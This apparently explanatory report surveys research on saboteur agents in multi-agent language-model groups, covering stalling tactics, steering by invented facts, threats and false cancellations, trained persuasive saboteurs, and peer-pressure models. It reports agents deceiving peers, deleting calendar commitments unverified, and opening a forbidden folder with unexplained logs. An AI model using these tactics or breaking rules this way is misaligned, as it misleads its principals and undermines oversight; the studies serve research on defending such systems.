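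According to the classical theory, most of these groups can reach agreement. Agents who can all message each other can do so despite *B* Byzantine members if the group has at least 3*B* + 1 members. With eight honest agents, groups with one, two or three saboteurs meet this condition, but the group with four does not, because it has twelve members and needs thirteen. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) examined whether language-model agents reach the agreement that the theory allows, and found that they failed to do so in groups well within the limit. The theory guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists, and agents that decide from a prompt do not necessarily follow one.

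### When nobody needs the staller's consent

A stalling agent has less power in a group that can finish without it. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed three honest agents and one insider at random positions on a line from 0 to 20. In the basic version of the experiment, all four ran on GPT-4o. The honest agents had ten rounds to meet at one position, and they succeeded as soon as all three were there, wherever the insider was.

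The group gathered in 95% of runs when a fourth honest agent took the insider's place, and in 86% when the insider was instructed to prevent agreement while seeming cooperative. The researchers also trained an insider by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for keeping the others apart. It learned to choose positions using a model that predicted how the honest agents would move, and a fixed template turned each choice into a message. The trained insider reduced the success rate to 83% and lengthened the average run from 4.3 rounds to 4.9.

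Each of these percentages covers 500 runs, so the drop from 95% is real, but the three-point difference between the two insiders could be chance. The results also varied with the honest agents' personalities, which the researchers set by prompt. A group of three suggestible agents fell from 96% to 72% with the simpler insider. A group of two stubborn agents and a neutral one did better with an insider than without. This was perhaps luck, since the figure for each group comes from only 50 runs.

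These losses are small compared with the collapse in the number game. The difference fits the idea that a staller does the most damage when the others need its consent, or think they do. But it could also have other causes, because Sun and colleagues used a different model, a smaller group and a smaller range of positions.

### An adviser who keeps the discussion open

A group can also stall when only one agent has the authority to decide. Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, paired a leader agent with an adviser that tried to mislead it. In the main task, the leader had to calculate the pressure water loses as it flows through a pipe. After discussing the problem with the adviser, the leader could announce a preliminary decision. It then had to reconsider and either confirm the decision or list what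 was still unclear. A run counted as undecided if the leader had not confirmed a decision after five cycles of discussion.

In the standard version, the adviser insisted that the friction factor was 25 divided by the Reynolds number, when the correct formula is 64 divided by that number. The leader ran on GPT-4o mini, and its instructions included a warning about misleading advice. In 30 runs, it accepted the false formula 43% of the time, rejected it 47% of the time and reached no decision 10% of the time.

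The result changed when the adviser had to devise its own way of misleading the leader instead of following a set formula. According to Wiesmeier and colleagues' supplement, 67% of those runs ended undecided, and the average discussion grew from 2.8 cycles to 4.2. The leader accepted a wrong answer in only 13% of runs. This adviser was therefore much better at stalling than the one with a set formula, but worse at steering, although it had been instructed only to bring about a wrong result. Perhaps its shifting arguments prolonged the discussion without giving the leader a definite answer to accept.

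The 67% is uncertain because it represents 20 runs out of 30, so the true rate could be anywhere from about half to four-fifths. The supplement also prints identical instructions for a second strategy, in which the adviser offers several alternatives, but that strategy left only 27% of runs undecided. One of the two sets of instructions is presumably a misprint. If not, the same instructions produced very different results. The scoring may also have affected the rate, because the leader had to announce a preliminary decision with an exact phrase, and the discussion would have continued if the leader settled on an answer without using it.

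A better model might not have this problem. Leaders running on GPT-4o and o3-mini were never misled and reached a decision in at least 97% of runs. But the researchers tested them only against the adviser with the fixed false formula, and another adviser was better at stalling.

Larger teams stalled more often. With five advisers, one or two of them misleading, between 43% and 57% of runs ended undecided. Some teams with only helpful advisers did worse than teams with a misleading one. The researchers think the leader, having read a warning about misleading advice, kept searching for a misleading adviser who did not exist. This resembles the effect of the warning in the number game.

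Removing the warning is not a good remedy, though, because without it the leader in the two-agent version chose the adviser's wrong answer in all 30 runs. The warning made the leader slower and sometimes indecisive, but it was also the leader's only real protection against steering. How much indecision is acceptable depends on the task. An engineer who gets no answer from the agents can do the calculation by hand, whereas a wrong answer may end up in the design.

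### Five stalling moves

One agent can stop a group from finishing in a few ways, which either recur in these studies or are available to any agent in the same position. An agent can also do each of them without meaning harm.

The simplest way is to object to each option in turn, as the faulty assistant did. One sign of this is that the objector rules out times but never suggests any. Alvarez's agent could respond by asking it for three times that would work, which an assistant whose calendar is merely crowded can usually provide. A careful staller could name three times it knows someone else can't make, but the group could then hold it to its claim that it is free at those times.

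Asking for a postponement sounds more cooperative, because the agent seems to object only to the date. It works when nobody in the conversation has the authority to refuse. The request then goes to a person who may not read it for days, and if that person agrees, the agent can ask again the following week.

An agent can also stall a group by demanding more checks. Such demands are hard to criticise, since agents that act on unverified claims run into other problems. But an agent can raise a doubt in one sentence, and the group may need a whole cycle of discussion to settle it. In the engineering task, five such doubts would have used up all the available time. Fresh doubts may well have helped the most successful adviser keep its leader undecided, though the overall figures don't show which arguments were effective. A group can limit the damage by agreeing on the list of checks before the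 discussion starts, or by asking an agent that wants another check what result would satisfy it.

Some moves work best when the group is almost finished. The saboteurs in the number game were told to propose values that would confuse or divide the others, while the honest agents were looking for the most popular number. Suppose five honest agents propose 20 and three propose 35. If a saboteur backs 35, the count becomes five to four, and the three have less reason to give way. Once they do, the saboteur can start promoting a third number. Similarly, in the staff meeting, a late objection led GPT-5.4 to cancel meetings it had already booked. Reopening a decision takes more work than delaying one, because the group has to collect everyone's consent again.

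Finally, an agent can withhold its vote. It doesn't have to send any messages, so it looks exactly like an agent that has gone offline. How well this works depends almost entirely on the rule for finishing. In the number game, one missing vote in nine made no difference to the count, but three in eleven meant that any single hesitant honest agent could keep the game going. In the scheduling test by Zou and colleagues, one agent can prevent the meeting by never writing it into its calendar.

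## How can one agent change what a group decides?

An agent that wants to stall a group succeeds if the group never decides, but one that wants to steer it needs the group to make a decision it would not otherwise have made. The steering agent has to keep the others' trust until they decide, so it usually behaves like a helpful colleague. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe three ways of steering by argument and test them on teams of language-model agents. Chugh and colleagues test two more methods, threats and false reports that something has changed.

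### Arguing for a worse option

The agent picks an option that is worse than the best one but hard to refute, and recommends it for reasons few would oppose, such as safety or simplicity. It never rejects the better option outright, but it dwells on its drawbacks and repeats its own recommendation every round until the others stop arguing. Xie and colleagues give the example of a programming team that takes one member's advice to guard against every possible error. The resulting program works, but it is inefficient and hard to maintain.

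Suppose Tuesday at 15:00 and Wednesday at 8:00 are both free on every calendar for the staff meeting, and everyone except John would prefer Tuesday. John's agent could keep pointing out, truthfully, that an afternoon seminar might overrun, whereas nothing can delay a meeting at 8:00. If the others give in, they have a slot that is free for everybody, and nobody has lied. A cautious colleague might argue the same way, so persistence alone is poor evidence of bad faith.

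### Changing the question

An agent can also change the group's goal without changing the options under discussion. It accepts the task, then raises a related problem as if it were part of that task. The others respond because the problem is real, and each reply makes it more central to the conversation. Eventually the group produces a good answer to the related problem instead of the assigned one. In Xie and colleagues' example, a user requests code for one problem, and a malicious agent draws attention to a subtask. The other agents build on its messages until the team delivers code for the subtask instead.

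Professor Alvarez wants a time when all the assistants can come. Sarah's agent might instead ask which time would disrupt the fewest courses. This sounds like a more considerate version of the same question, but the best answer could be a slot when John is teaching. Anyone who compares the result with the professor's request will notice the change, but an agent that works from a summary of the conversation may not have the original request.

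### Inventing a fact

A false statement can change a group's decision faster than an argument can. The agent confidently presents it as background knowledge, such as a technical standard or an official rule. Other agents then reason from it, and once one of them repeats it, the claim seems to have two sources. Xie and colleagues describe a saboteur that recommends a nonexistent software library. The team adopts the library without checking, and the program fails when the user runs it.

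Sarah's agent might claim that the department doesn't allow staff meetings before ten, which would rule out Monday at 9:00. Alvarez's agent could look this up, just as a programming agent could try to install the library. The strategy depends on the other agents not checking the claim because it sounds like common knowledge.

### One saboteur, six sets of questions

Xie and colleagues tried these strategies on teams running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One member of each team, placed at random, had covert instructions to sabotage the work while keeping to its role. The teams answered 100 questions from each of six datasets:

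- MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice exam questions
- GSM8K: school mathematics problems in words
- Arithmetic: calculations
- Biographies: short factual accounts of people's lives
- HumanEval: small programming tasks, in which the program has to pass a set of tests

The researchers also compared three communication structures, which determine who can send messages to whom. In the decentralised structure, the agents discussed each problem as equals and then voted. In the centralised one, a coordinator divided up the task and a validator checked the solvers' work. The layered structure was a hierarchy with an analyst at the top, solvers in the middle and a validator at the bottom.

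In a separate delay condition, the saboteur tried to waste the team's time without changing its answer. It raised minor concerns, went into needless detail and asked for exhaustive checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that decentralised teams got right.

| Saboteur's strategy | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | Biographies | Arithmetic | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No saboteur | 85 | 58 | 96 | 70 | 62 | 84 |
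| Worse option | 73 | 46 | 85 | 68 | 57 | 74 |
| Changed question | 79 | 50 | 89 | 61 | 55 | 51 |
| Invented fact | 76 | 51 | 67 | 45 | 48 | 55 |
| Delay | 83 | 57 | 95 | 73 | 62 | 77 |

Invented facts lowered scores the most in these teams, by an average of 19 percentage points across the six datasets. Changing the question lowered them by 12 points and arguing for a worse option by 9. In the other two structures, each strategy lowered scores by 7 to 12 points on average, but single results varied a lot. For example, changing the question lowered the GSM8K score by 25 points in layered teams and by 7 in decentralised ones.

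The largest falls were on HumanEval, from 84% to 55% with invented facts and to 51% with a changed question, probably because a program has to solve exactly the problem in the request and one false assumption can break it. A saboteur can do less damage on a multiple-choice question, since the group still has to pick one of the listed answers. Each result is based on 100 questions, so falls of around 30 points are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 55% and 51% could easily be, and so could many of the smaller drops.

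The scoring doesn't suit the first strategy well. When a multiple-choice question has one right answer, a "defensible but worse" option is a wrong answer. On HumanEval, a clumsy program that passes the tests counts as a success, so the overcautious programmer in Xie and colleagues' own example would have done no measurable harm. The experiment may therefore understate how often a saboteur can get a group to accept a poor solution that works.

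Unlike steering, delay mainly increased the use of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process and providers charge for. On MMLU, the average rose from about 6,500 to 10,900 tokens per question, or 68%, while accuracy fell from 85% to 83%, which could be chance. The three steering strategies raised token use by at most 18% on the same questions. Across all the datasets and structures, delay raised it by 15% to 83%. An operator who monitored only the bill might have caught the delaying agent but missed the three that changed answers.

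### Threats and false cancellations

GPT-4o mini was a weak model by the standards of late 2026. Newer models are probably harder to mislead, but they can still be misled. Chugh and colleagues tried two other strategies on agents running on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The first was social pressure. The faulty agent finds something its target would want to avoid, says it will happen if the target refuses, and names the only outcome it will accept. In the experiment, two students' agents shared a conversation with Professor Alvarez's agent. The faulty one was to threaten to report the professor to the department for discrimination unless the professor cancelled a prior commitment and accepted a particular time. Both open threats and softer appeals worked in some runs. The professor's agent moved the commitment or booked over it on GPT-5.4, and shortened the professor's attendance on Opus.

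The other strategy was to report falsely that circumstances had changed. The faulty agent says that whatever was blocking its request has gone, then asks for the slot. For example, the agent of a student called Diego was trying to book a time when Professor Alvarez was busy. It told Alvarez's agent that the other commitment was off, and Alvarez's agent deleted the commitment and booked Diego's meeting. Such a claim is harder to check than an invented rule. A cancelled event stays on the calendar until somebody removes it, so someone has to ask the event's organiser or the professor.

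The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | All agents on GPT-5.4 | One agent on Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student's agent puts pressure on the professor's agent | 30% | 10% |
| Professor's agent reports a false cancellation to a student's agent | 100% | 30% |
| Student's agent reports a false cancellation to the professor's agent | 100% | 20% |

False cancellations worked every time when all the agents ran on GPT-5.4. In some runs, the deceived agent recognised that nobody had verified the cancellation but changed the calendar anyway. So making agents better at spotting unverified claims may not be enough. Agents also need a reason to check before they delete something, and nothing in the instructions for these agents gave them one.

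Agents sometimes spread these falsehoods without lying. Models that refused to deceive anyone still relayed a false claim of a cancellation when their principal had stated it as fact.

The results are weak evidence that Opus is harder to steer than GPT-5.4. Chugh and colleagues refined their attack prompts on groups that ran entirely on GPT-5.4, then used the same prompts on the mixed groups. They expect that further refinement would raise the success rate in the mixed groups too. In most of their experiments, the professor agent ran on Opus. If it did here, Opus was the target in one deception test and the deceiver in the other. The social pressure rates of 30% and 10% represent three successes and one if each comes from ten runs, as in their other experiments.

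### Debates with a right answer

Most research on steering uses debates, a technique for getting better answers out of language models. Several agents answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. The majority answer becomes the group's answer. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) was one of the early tests of this method with a saboteur present. Its debates had three agents and three rounds, and one agent had to defend a wrong answer throughout. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law.

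In one debate, agents were asked why C programs are prone to buffer overflows, in which data spills out of the memory set aside for it. Both honest agents correctly answered that some of C's built-in functions do not check the length of a text. The saboteur blamed a missing check on external memory. After reading this argument, one honest agent switched to the saboteur's answer, explaining that it was broader. The other kept its answer but was outvoted two to one.

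A saboteur that convinces nobody can still lower a group's accuracy with its own vote. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore measured how much accuracy changed between the first and last rounds of debate. Since the saboteur votes for the wrong answer in both, most of the change should reflect the debate's effect on the honest agents. In groups running on GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points, depending on the subject. Groups running on one of three small open models lost between 9 and 25 points. GPT-4o groups largely resisted the saboteur, with results ranging from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9, and their honest agents agreed with it less at the end than at the start.

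That resistance weakened when the saboteur wrote several arguments each time and a second model picked the most convincing one. GPT-4o groups went from gaining 2.6 points on the misconception questions to losing 5. For GPT-3.5, the loss grew from 25.6 to 32.4 points.

In debates run by Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) in *When collaboration fails*, a single adversary lowered accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. The adversary relied on coherent, confident arguments rather than on hidden instructions to the other models. Kraidia and colleagues also found that letting it look up documents could make it more persuasive, even when the documents were a poor match, because its flawed arguments seemed more credible. In Amayuelas and colleagues' experiments, however, extra documents made the attack slightly stronger with GPT-4o and slightly weaker with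 GPT-3.5.

These percentages come from different models and questions, so they are hard to compare. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods of selecting arguments on the same task, with one saboteur and three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B. Without a saboteur, the honest agents answered 68.9% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Their accuracy fell to 57.8% with Amayuelas and colleagues' method and 56.4% with Kraidia and colleagues', so the two methods were about equally strong.

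Ju and colleagues then trained a much stronger saboteur. They used records of past debates to train a model that imitates the honest agents. The saboteur practised on these imitations and was rewarded for moving them towards a particular wrong answer. In a real debate, it drafted several arguments and sent the one most likely to persuade the imitations. The honest agents' accuracy dropped to 25.4%, although the saboteur ran on a smaller model than they did.

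The researchers counted only the honest agents' answers, so the saboteur had no vote in this result. In at least 68.5% of debates, most of the honest agents ended up on the specific wrong answer it was promoting. Such an attack takes preparation, including obtaining the honest agents' instructions and about 3,000 recorded debates. A long-standing member of a group might be able to collect these, but an agent that joins for a single meeting could not.

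Ju and colleagues report that the saboteur had learned to present a derivation that seemed to lead to the wrong answer, assert that answer with confidence, and claim that the group had already agreed on it. The false claim of agreement may help a lone agent because real majorities are very persuasive. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent make a decision after hearing from five advisers. Most models could handle one or two advisers arguing for a wrong answer, but their accuracy fell sharply when three of the five did.

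A lone adviser could also gain influence by writing more. When Ko and colleagues lengthened its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, the deciding agent's accuracy fell on most tasks. For Qwen2.5 14B, it fell by about 10 points on questions whose text contained the answer.

### Groups in which nobody is lying

An agent can mislead a group while trying to help it. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which every agent followed the rules and none meant to deceive, but some had read a false passage about the question, as any agent that searches the web might. They used three open models and questions about common sense, general knowledge and morality.

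Reading a relevant false passage lowered a lone agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. To see what discussion added, Becker and colleagues compared three-agent debates with majority votes among three agents that answered separately. Both groups had the same number of agents who had read the false passage. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the separate answers. On the moral questions, it was 7 to 12 points worse when the debating agents voted, because the misinformed agent persuaded peers who would otherwise have outvoted it. When two or all three agents were misinformed, debate usually helped, by as much as 24 points.

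The misinformed agent disagreed with its peers much more often than the others did, so it had more chances to change their minds. In each disagreement, though, a peer was no more likely to adopt its answer than that of any other dissenting agent. The misinformed agent also had far more influence when it spoke last. On the common-sense questions, true information spread better than false information. Giving one agent a true passage produced 48–81% of the benefit of informing all three, while giving one agent a false passage did 25–28% of the harm of misinforming all three.

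These debates probably overstate the effect of ordinary misinformation, since Becker and colleagues used only passages that two other models had judged misleading. In them, a sincere agent with a false belief swayed its peers about as well as any other dissenter, while Ju and colleagues' trained saboteur could take over most debates. Skill at persuasion seems to account for much of the difference, although the two studies used different models and questions.

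### Why steering was rare in the number game

Saboteurs rarely steered the outcome in the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, but the game gave them little to steer. This result may therefore be compatible with the debate studies, even though it seems to conflict with them.

None of the agents had a stake in which number won, and no number was correct. A saboteur couldn't invent a fact about the answer or argue for a worse option, because every option was equally good. It could still have moved the group to a different number, but the scoring treated any honest agent's starting number as valid, so it would have missed a move to one of those. With eight honest agents, up to eight of the 51 possible numbers were valid. In a debate over an exam question, only one answer is right, so moving the group to any other answer counts as damage.

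The saboteurs were also instructed to prevent agreement, and Ju and colleagues' results suggest that a saboteur's goal affects whether it steers a group or stalls it. They used similar training to make one saboteur promote a wrong answer in debates and another keep three honest agents apart in a game where they had to meet at one position on a line. The second saboteur cut the share of games in which the honest agents met from 46% to 14%.

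How each task ends also matters. These debates stop after a set number of rounds and take the answer with the most support, so a saboteur can't win by stalling until time runs out, as it can in the number game. Scheduling a staff meeting has features of both, since there is a deadline but also several acceptable times, and the principals care which one is chosen. To measure steering in the number game, researchers could give the saboteur a target number and compare how often the group ends on that number with how often it does so when the same agent is honest.

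## Why do honest agents give way to a faulty one?

In the debates above, honest agents often dropped a right answer after reading a saboteur's wrong one. Comparing their first and last answers shows that they switched, but not how. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) follows the change round by round with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an equation that social scientists use for human opinions. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini gives the analogy of a neighbour who keeps claiming that you make noise at night. Whether the other residents believe the claim depends on how stubborn and well connected the neighbour is, and on how willing the others are to change their minds.

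### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

In an older model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with an average of the opinions around them. Friedkin and Johnsen added what *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models, calls an innate opinion, which stays private and fixed and keeps pulling its owner back. In Abedini and colleagues' version, agent *i* changes its belief after each round of messages as follows:

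bᵢ(t+1) = gᵢ sᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) aᵢ bᵢ(t) + (1 − gᵢ)(1 − aᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

- bᵢ(t) is the agent's belief in round *t*, given as a probability for each possible answer.
- sᵢ is its innate belief, which it held before the discussion.
- gᵢ is its stubbornness, from 0 to 1, meaning how strongly it holds to that innate belief.
- aᵢ, also from 0 to 1, is the weight it gives to its own belief in the previous round.
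- wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that goes to agent *j*. The shares add up to 1.

The new belief is therefore a weighted average of the agent's initial belief, its previous belief and its peers' current beliefs. A saboteur that never moves from its initial belief has a stubbornness of 1.

### One agent that never moves

Suppose a group is choosing between Tuesday and Wednesday for the staff meeting. A belief of 0 means certainty that Tuesday is better, and 1 means certainty that Wednesday is. The *n* honest agents all start at 0, and one saboteur stays at 1 whatever anyone says. Everyone hears everyone else equally. The honest agents all have the same stubbornness *g* and give no weight to their own previous belief (a = 0).

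The honest agents are all in the same position, so they always share the same belief. Call the point where it stops changing *x*. Each honest agent hears *n* others. One of them is the saboteur, at 1, and the remaining n − 1 are at *x*, so the average of what it hears is (1 + (n − 1)x) / n. Its innate belief of 0 contributes nothing, which leaves:

x = (1 − g) × (1 + (n − 1)x) / n

Multiplying both sides by *n* and collecting the terms in *x* gives x(1 + g(n − 1)) = 1 − g, and so:

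x = (1 − g) / (1 + g(n − 1))

| Stubbornness of the honest agents (g) | Final belief with 5 honest agents | Final belief with 20 honest agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

If the honest agents have no stubbornness at all, they all eventually adopt the saboteur's belief, and a larger group only takes longer to do so. The saboteur shifts their beliefs a little in every round, and nothing pulls them back towards Tuesday. After ten rounds, five honest agents would hold a belief of 0.89 and twenty would hold 0.40, so a group that stops talking early is swayed less than one that continues until its beliefs settle.

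A little stubbornness changes this a lot, especially in a large group. The belief ends up past halfway only if *g* is less than 1 / (n + 1), which is about 0.17 for five honest agents and 0.05 for twenty. Halfway matters because agents eventually have to vote. At 0.64, all five honest agents think Wednesday is the better choice and would vote for it, although they began certain of Tuesday.

Most of the saboteur's influence reaches each honest agent through other honest agents. With five honest agents and a stubbornness of 0.1, each ends at 0.64, of which 0.18 comes directly from the saboteur and 0.46 from honest agents that have already moved. Each agent sees five peers leaning towards Wednesday and cannot tell that they all got the idea from the same source.

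### How well the model fits real discussions

Language models don't calculate any of this when they read a message. Abedini and colleagues had agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and report in each round how likely they thought each answer was. They looked for the values of *g*, *a* and *w* that best reproduced these reports. They used 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of common sense, and 100 from ToolBench, where the agents had to pick the right software tool for a request. One agent in each group had instructions to keep defending a wrong answer. In some groups, every agent could message every other agent. The other groups were stars, in which all messages passed through one central agent, and the saboteur was either that agent or one of the agents connected to it.

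The table shows the fit as R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an equation that does no better than always guessing the average. For the last two columns, the researchers fitted the equation to rounds 0 to 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10.

| Language model | All rounds, CommonsenseQA | All rounds, ToolBench | Predicted rounds, CommonsenseQA | Predicted rounds, ToolBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
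| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.966 | 0.962 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.972 | 0.976 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.968 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.956 | 0.947 | 0.927 | 0.903 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.927 | 0.944 | 0.857 | 0.899 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.766 |

These are averages over the three communication structures. The equation fits surprisingly well given how simple it is. The fit is worst for the smallest language model, whose beliefs fluctuated more.

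I'd find the predictions more convincing if they covered earlier rounds. Discussions of this kind usually settle within ten rounds, so a forecast that nothing would change after round 7 might have scored well too. A good fit also describes how beliefs move without explaining why an agent is as stubborn as it is.

That stubbornness isn't fixed, either. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, applied the same equation to GPT-5.4 Mini and found that the values changed from question to question, so an agent might hold firm on one and give way on the next. The group's answer tended to follow one or a few agents, mainly those whose initial beliefs were more concentrated on a single answer than their peers'. Giving confident agents more influence makes sense if they are usually right, but a saboteur can act certain of an answer it knows to be wrong.

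### What peer pressure does to agents

Agents give up right answers even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, set up debates among three agents running on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B, in ten combinations. They compared a majority vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. On common-sense questions, debate lowered accuracy in all ten combinations, by between 0.8 and 8 percentage points. On MMLU, it lowered accuracy in seven, including a drop from 40% to 28% for a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. On school mathematics, debate raised accuracy in six of the ten. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

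Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues also tried telling the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their payoff. This didn't significantly reduce the switches from right to wrong, and in many cases the agents made more of them.

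In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured the pressure more precisely by scripting the peers. Each of 23 open models answered a question alone, then answered again after reading what its supposed peers thought. On MMLU, one wrong peer reversed 11% of right answers, and four wrong peers in agreement reversed 23%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the figures were 37% and 55%. When an agent gave up a right answer, it nearly always adopted the one its peers had named, so the peers were steering its choice as well as making it doubt its first answer.

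Some of the abandoned answers must have been lucky guesses, and an agent loses little by giving up a guess. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that an agent had kept when one wrong peer disagreed. Four wrong peers still overturned 15% of these answers on MMLU and 34% on GPQA.

The influence of misleading peers depends on the model they run on as well as their number. Ko and colleagues had one agent make a decision after hearing from five advisers. The same number of misleading advisers did more damage when they ran on a more capable model. Qwen2.5 14B advisers were sometimes more effective than GPT-4o advisers at misleading another Qwen model, perhaps because the two Qwen models wrote in a similar style. A more capable deciding agent was not always safer. Appeals to expertise or logic lowered the 14B model's accuracy on exam questions but added little to the majority's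 effect on the 7B model.

### Arguments against changes of mind

These studies used questions with a right answer, whereas the security company Check Point tested whether teammates could get an agent to break a rule. Laurmaa describes the experiment in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. The agent worked in a finance team and had to write a report that required a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. It should have reported the obstacle and requested assistance. Ten scripted teammates posted updates on a message board, which the agent saw before every step.

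Direct arguments made the agent less likely to open the folder. It opened the folder in 33% of runs with no pressure, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that a brief look would do less harm than three blocked tickets, and 17% when a teammate who had helped earlier asked for a favour in return.

Changes of mind had the opposite effect. Teammates first agreed with the rule, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to follow them. One reversal raised the rate from 33% to 48%. In the main experiment, which had its own baseline, the rate was 44% with no reversals, 74% with four and 98% with eight.

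In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never cited a teammate as a reason. About 90% of the time it gave no explanation, and otherwise it cited an unverified message saying that the restriction had been lifted, so someone reading only that agent's log would have missed the cause.

The experiment used one unnamed model in one scenario, which the researchers had adjusted so that the agent started out roughly undecided. An agent with a firmer view of the rule would presumably move less. Check Point also has a commercial interest because it sells software to control agents, though that interest doesn't obviously explain the contrast between arguments and reversals. For a lone saboteur, the relevant figure is the 15-point rise after one reversal. To reach 98%, it would have to win over several honest teammates first, or control several accounts.

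The result also complicates the picture of the saboteur as an agent that never changes its position. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an agent that wavers has less influence than one that insists. Here, an agent that had openly agreed with everyone and then changed its mind was more persuasive than one that had argued for the violation all along. Perhaps the persistent agent's arguments were easy to recognise as pressure to break a rule, which developers train models to resist, whereas arguments for a wrong exam answer don't look like such pressure.

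### Trained to please?

One common explanation is that training makes language models too agreeable. Developers adjust them using human ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that match their beliefs. The habit of agreeing with users, known as sycophancy, could carry over to other agents.

A model may abandon a correct answer just because someone objects to it. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B answer trivia questions, then replied to each answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" Accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, although the reply contained no fact or argument. Rank has an effect too. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study that gave paired agents different ranks, such as manager and employee. The lower-ranking agents were easier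 to persuade and more likely to follow unsafe requests.

But a general wish to please doesn't fit the Check Point results, in which the agent became more obedient to the rule when a teammate asked for a favour. A wish to please should also make agents defer to people more than to other agents, but Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found the opposite in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They tested 12 open models, each of which saw seven peers agree on a wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 17.4% of the time when the peers were labelled as AI assistants, 11.8% when they were labelled as human and 13.3% when they had no labels. The models may have assumed that unlabelled peers were human, but that would not explain why AI peers had more influence.

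### Agreement as evidence

Alternatively, agents may yield because they treat agreement among their peers as a sign that the peers are right, which it often is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each agent has a 70% chance of getting it right, independently of the others. If one agent's four peers all give the other answer, the chance that they are right is about 93%, so the agent would be making a mistake by keeping its own.

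But peers are rarely independent. They may run on the same model, and after a round of debate they have all read each other's messages. In the worked example above, an agent that treated its honest colleagues as independent witnesses would count the saboteur's message several times.

This explanation fits the finding, in both Hussain and Nielbo's tests and Check Point's, that pressure grows with the number of peers. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal after initial agreement looks like a sign of new information, which would explain why it worked better than an argument. Tone seems to matter less than substance. Hussain and Nielbo found that peers who stated a wrong answer with great certainty were less persuasive than peers who just stated it, while peers who added a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive. This doesn't contradict Bause and colleagues, who inferred confidence from the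 spread of an agent's beliefs, not from how sure it sounded.

However, agents don't treat agreement only as evidence. Soffer and colleagues told models that they belonged to Group Blue and that the other participants were either Blue or Green. The colours had no further meaning, so they were no guide to who was likely to be right. Models adopted a wrong answer 16.4% of the time when seven Blue peers gave it, but only 4.2% of the time when seven Green peers did.

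Group membership also affected how the models responded to a peer with the correct answer. On average across Soffer and colleagues' groupings, a correct peer from the same group as the wrong majority made no real difference. If the majority belonged to the model's own group and the correct peer did not, the model followed the majority more often than it did with no correct peer at all (21.4% of the time against 16.7%). Hussain and Nielbo, who used no group labels, found that one correct dissenter reduced conformity from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU. Whether an honest agent helps by speaking up against a saboteur may therefore depend on which group the others think it belongs to.

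Asking the models to reason step by step before answering halved their conformity to unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and mostly removed the effect of group membership. But Ko and colleagues found that a reasoning model in the deciding role was about as susceptible as the others.

### No way to check

The best-supported explanation is that an agent gives way when it can't check the answer for itself. Hussain and Nielbo compared 57 MMLU subjects and found that the better the models did on a subject, the less often wrong peers swayed them (a correlation of −0.92). Model size made no difference. On SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts, four wrong peers reversed 71% of right answers, and numbers and dates were the easiest to overturn. You can't work out the year something happened by thinking harder, and if four colleagues remember a different year, you probably doubt your memory.

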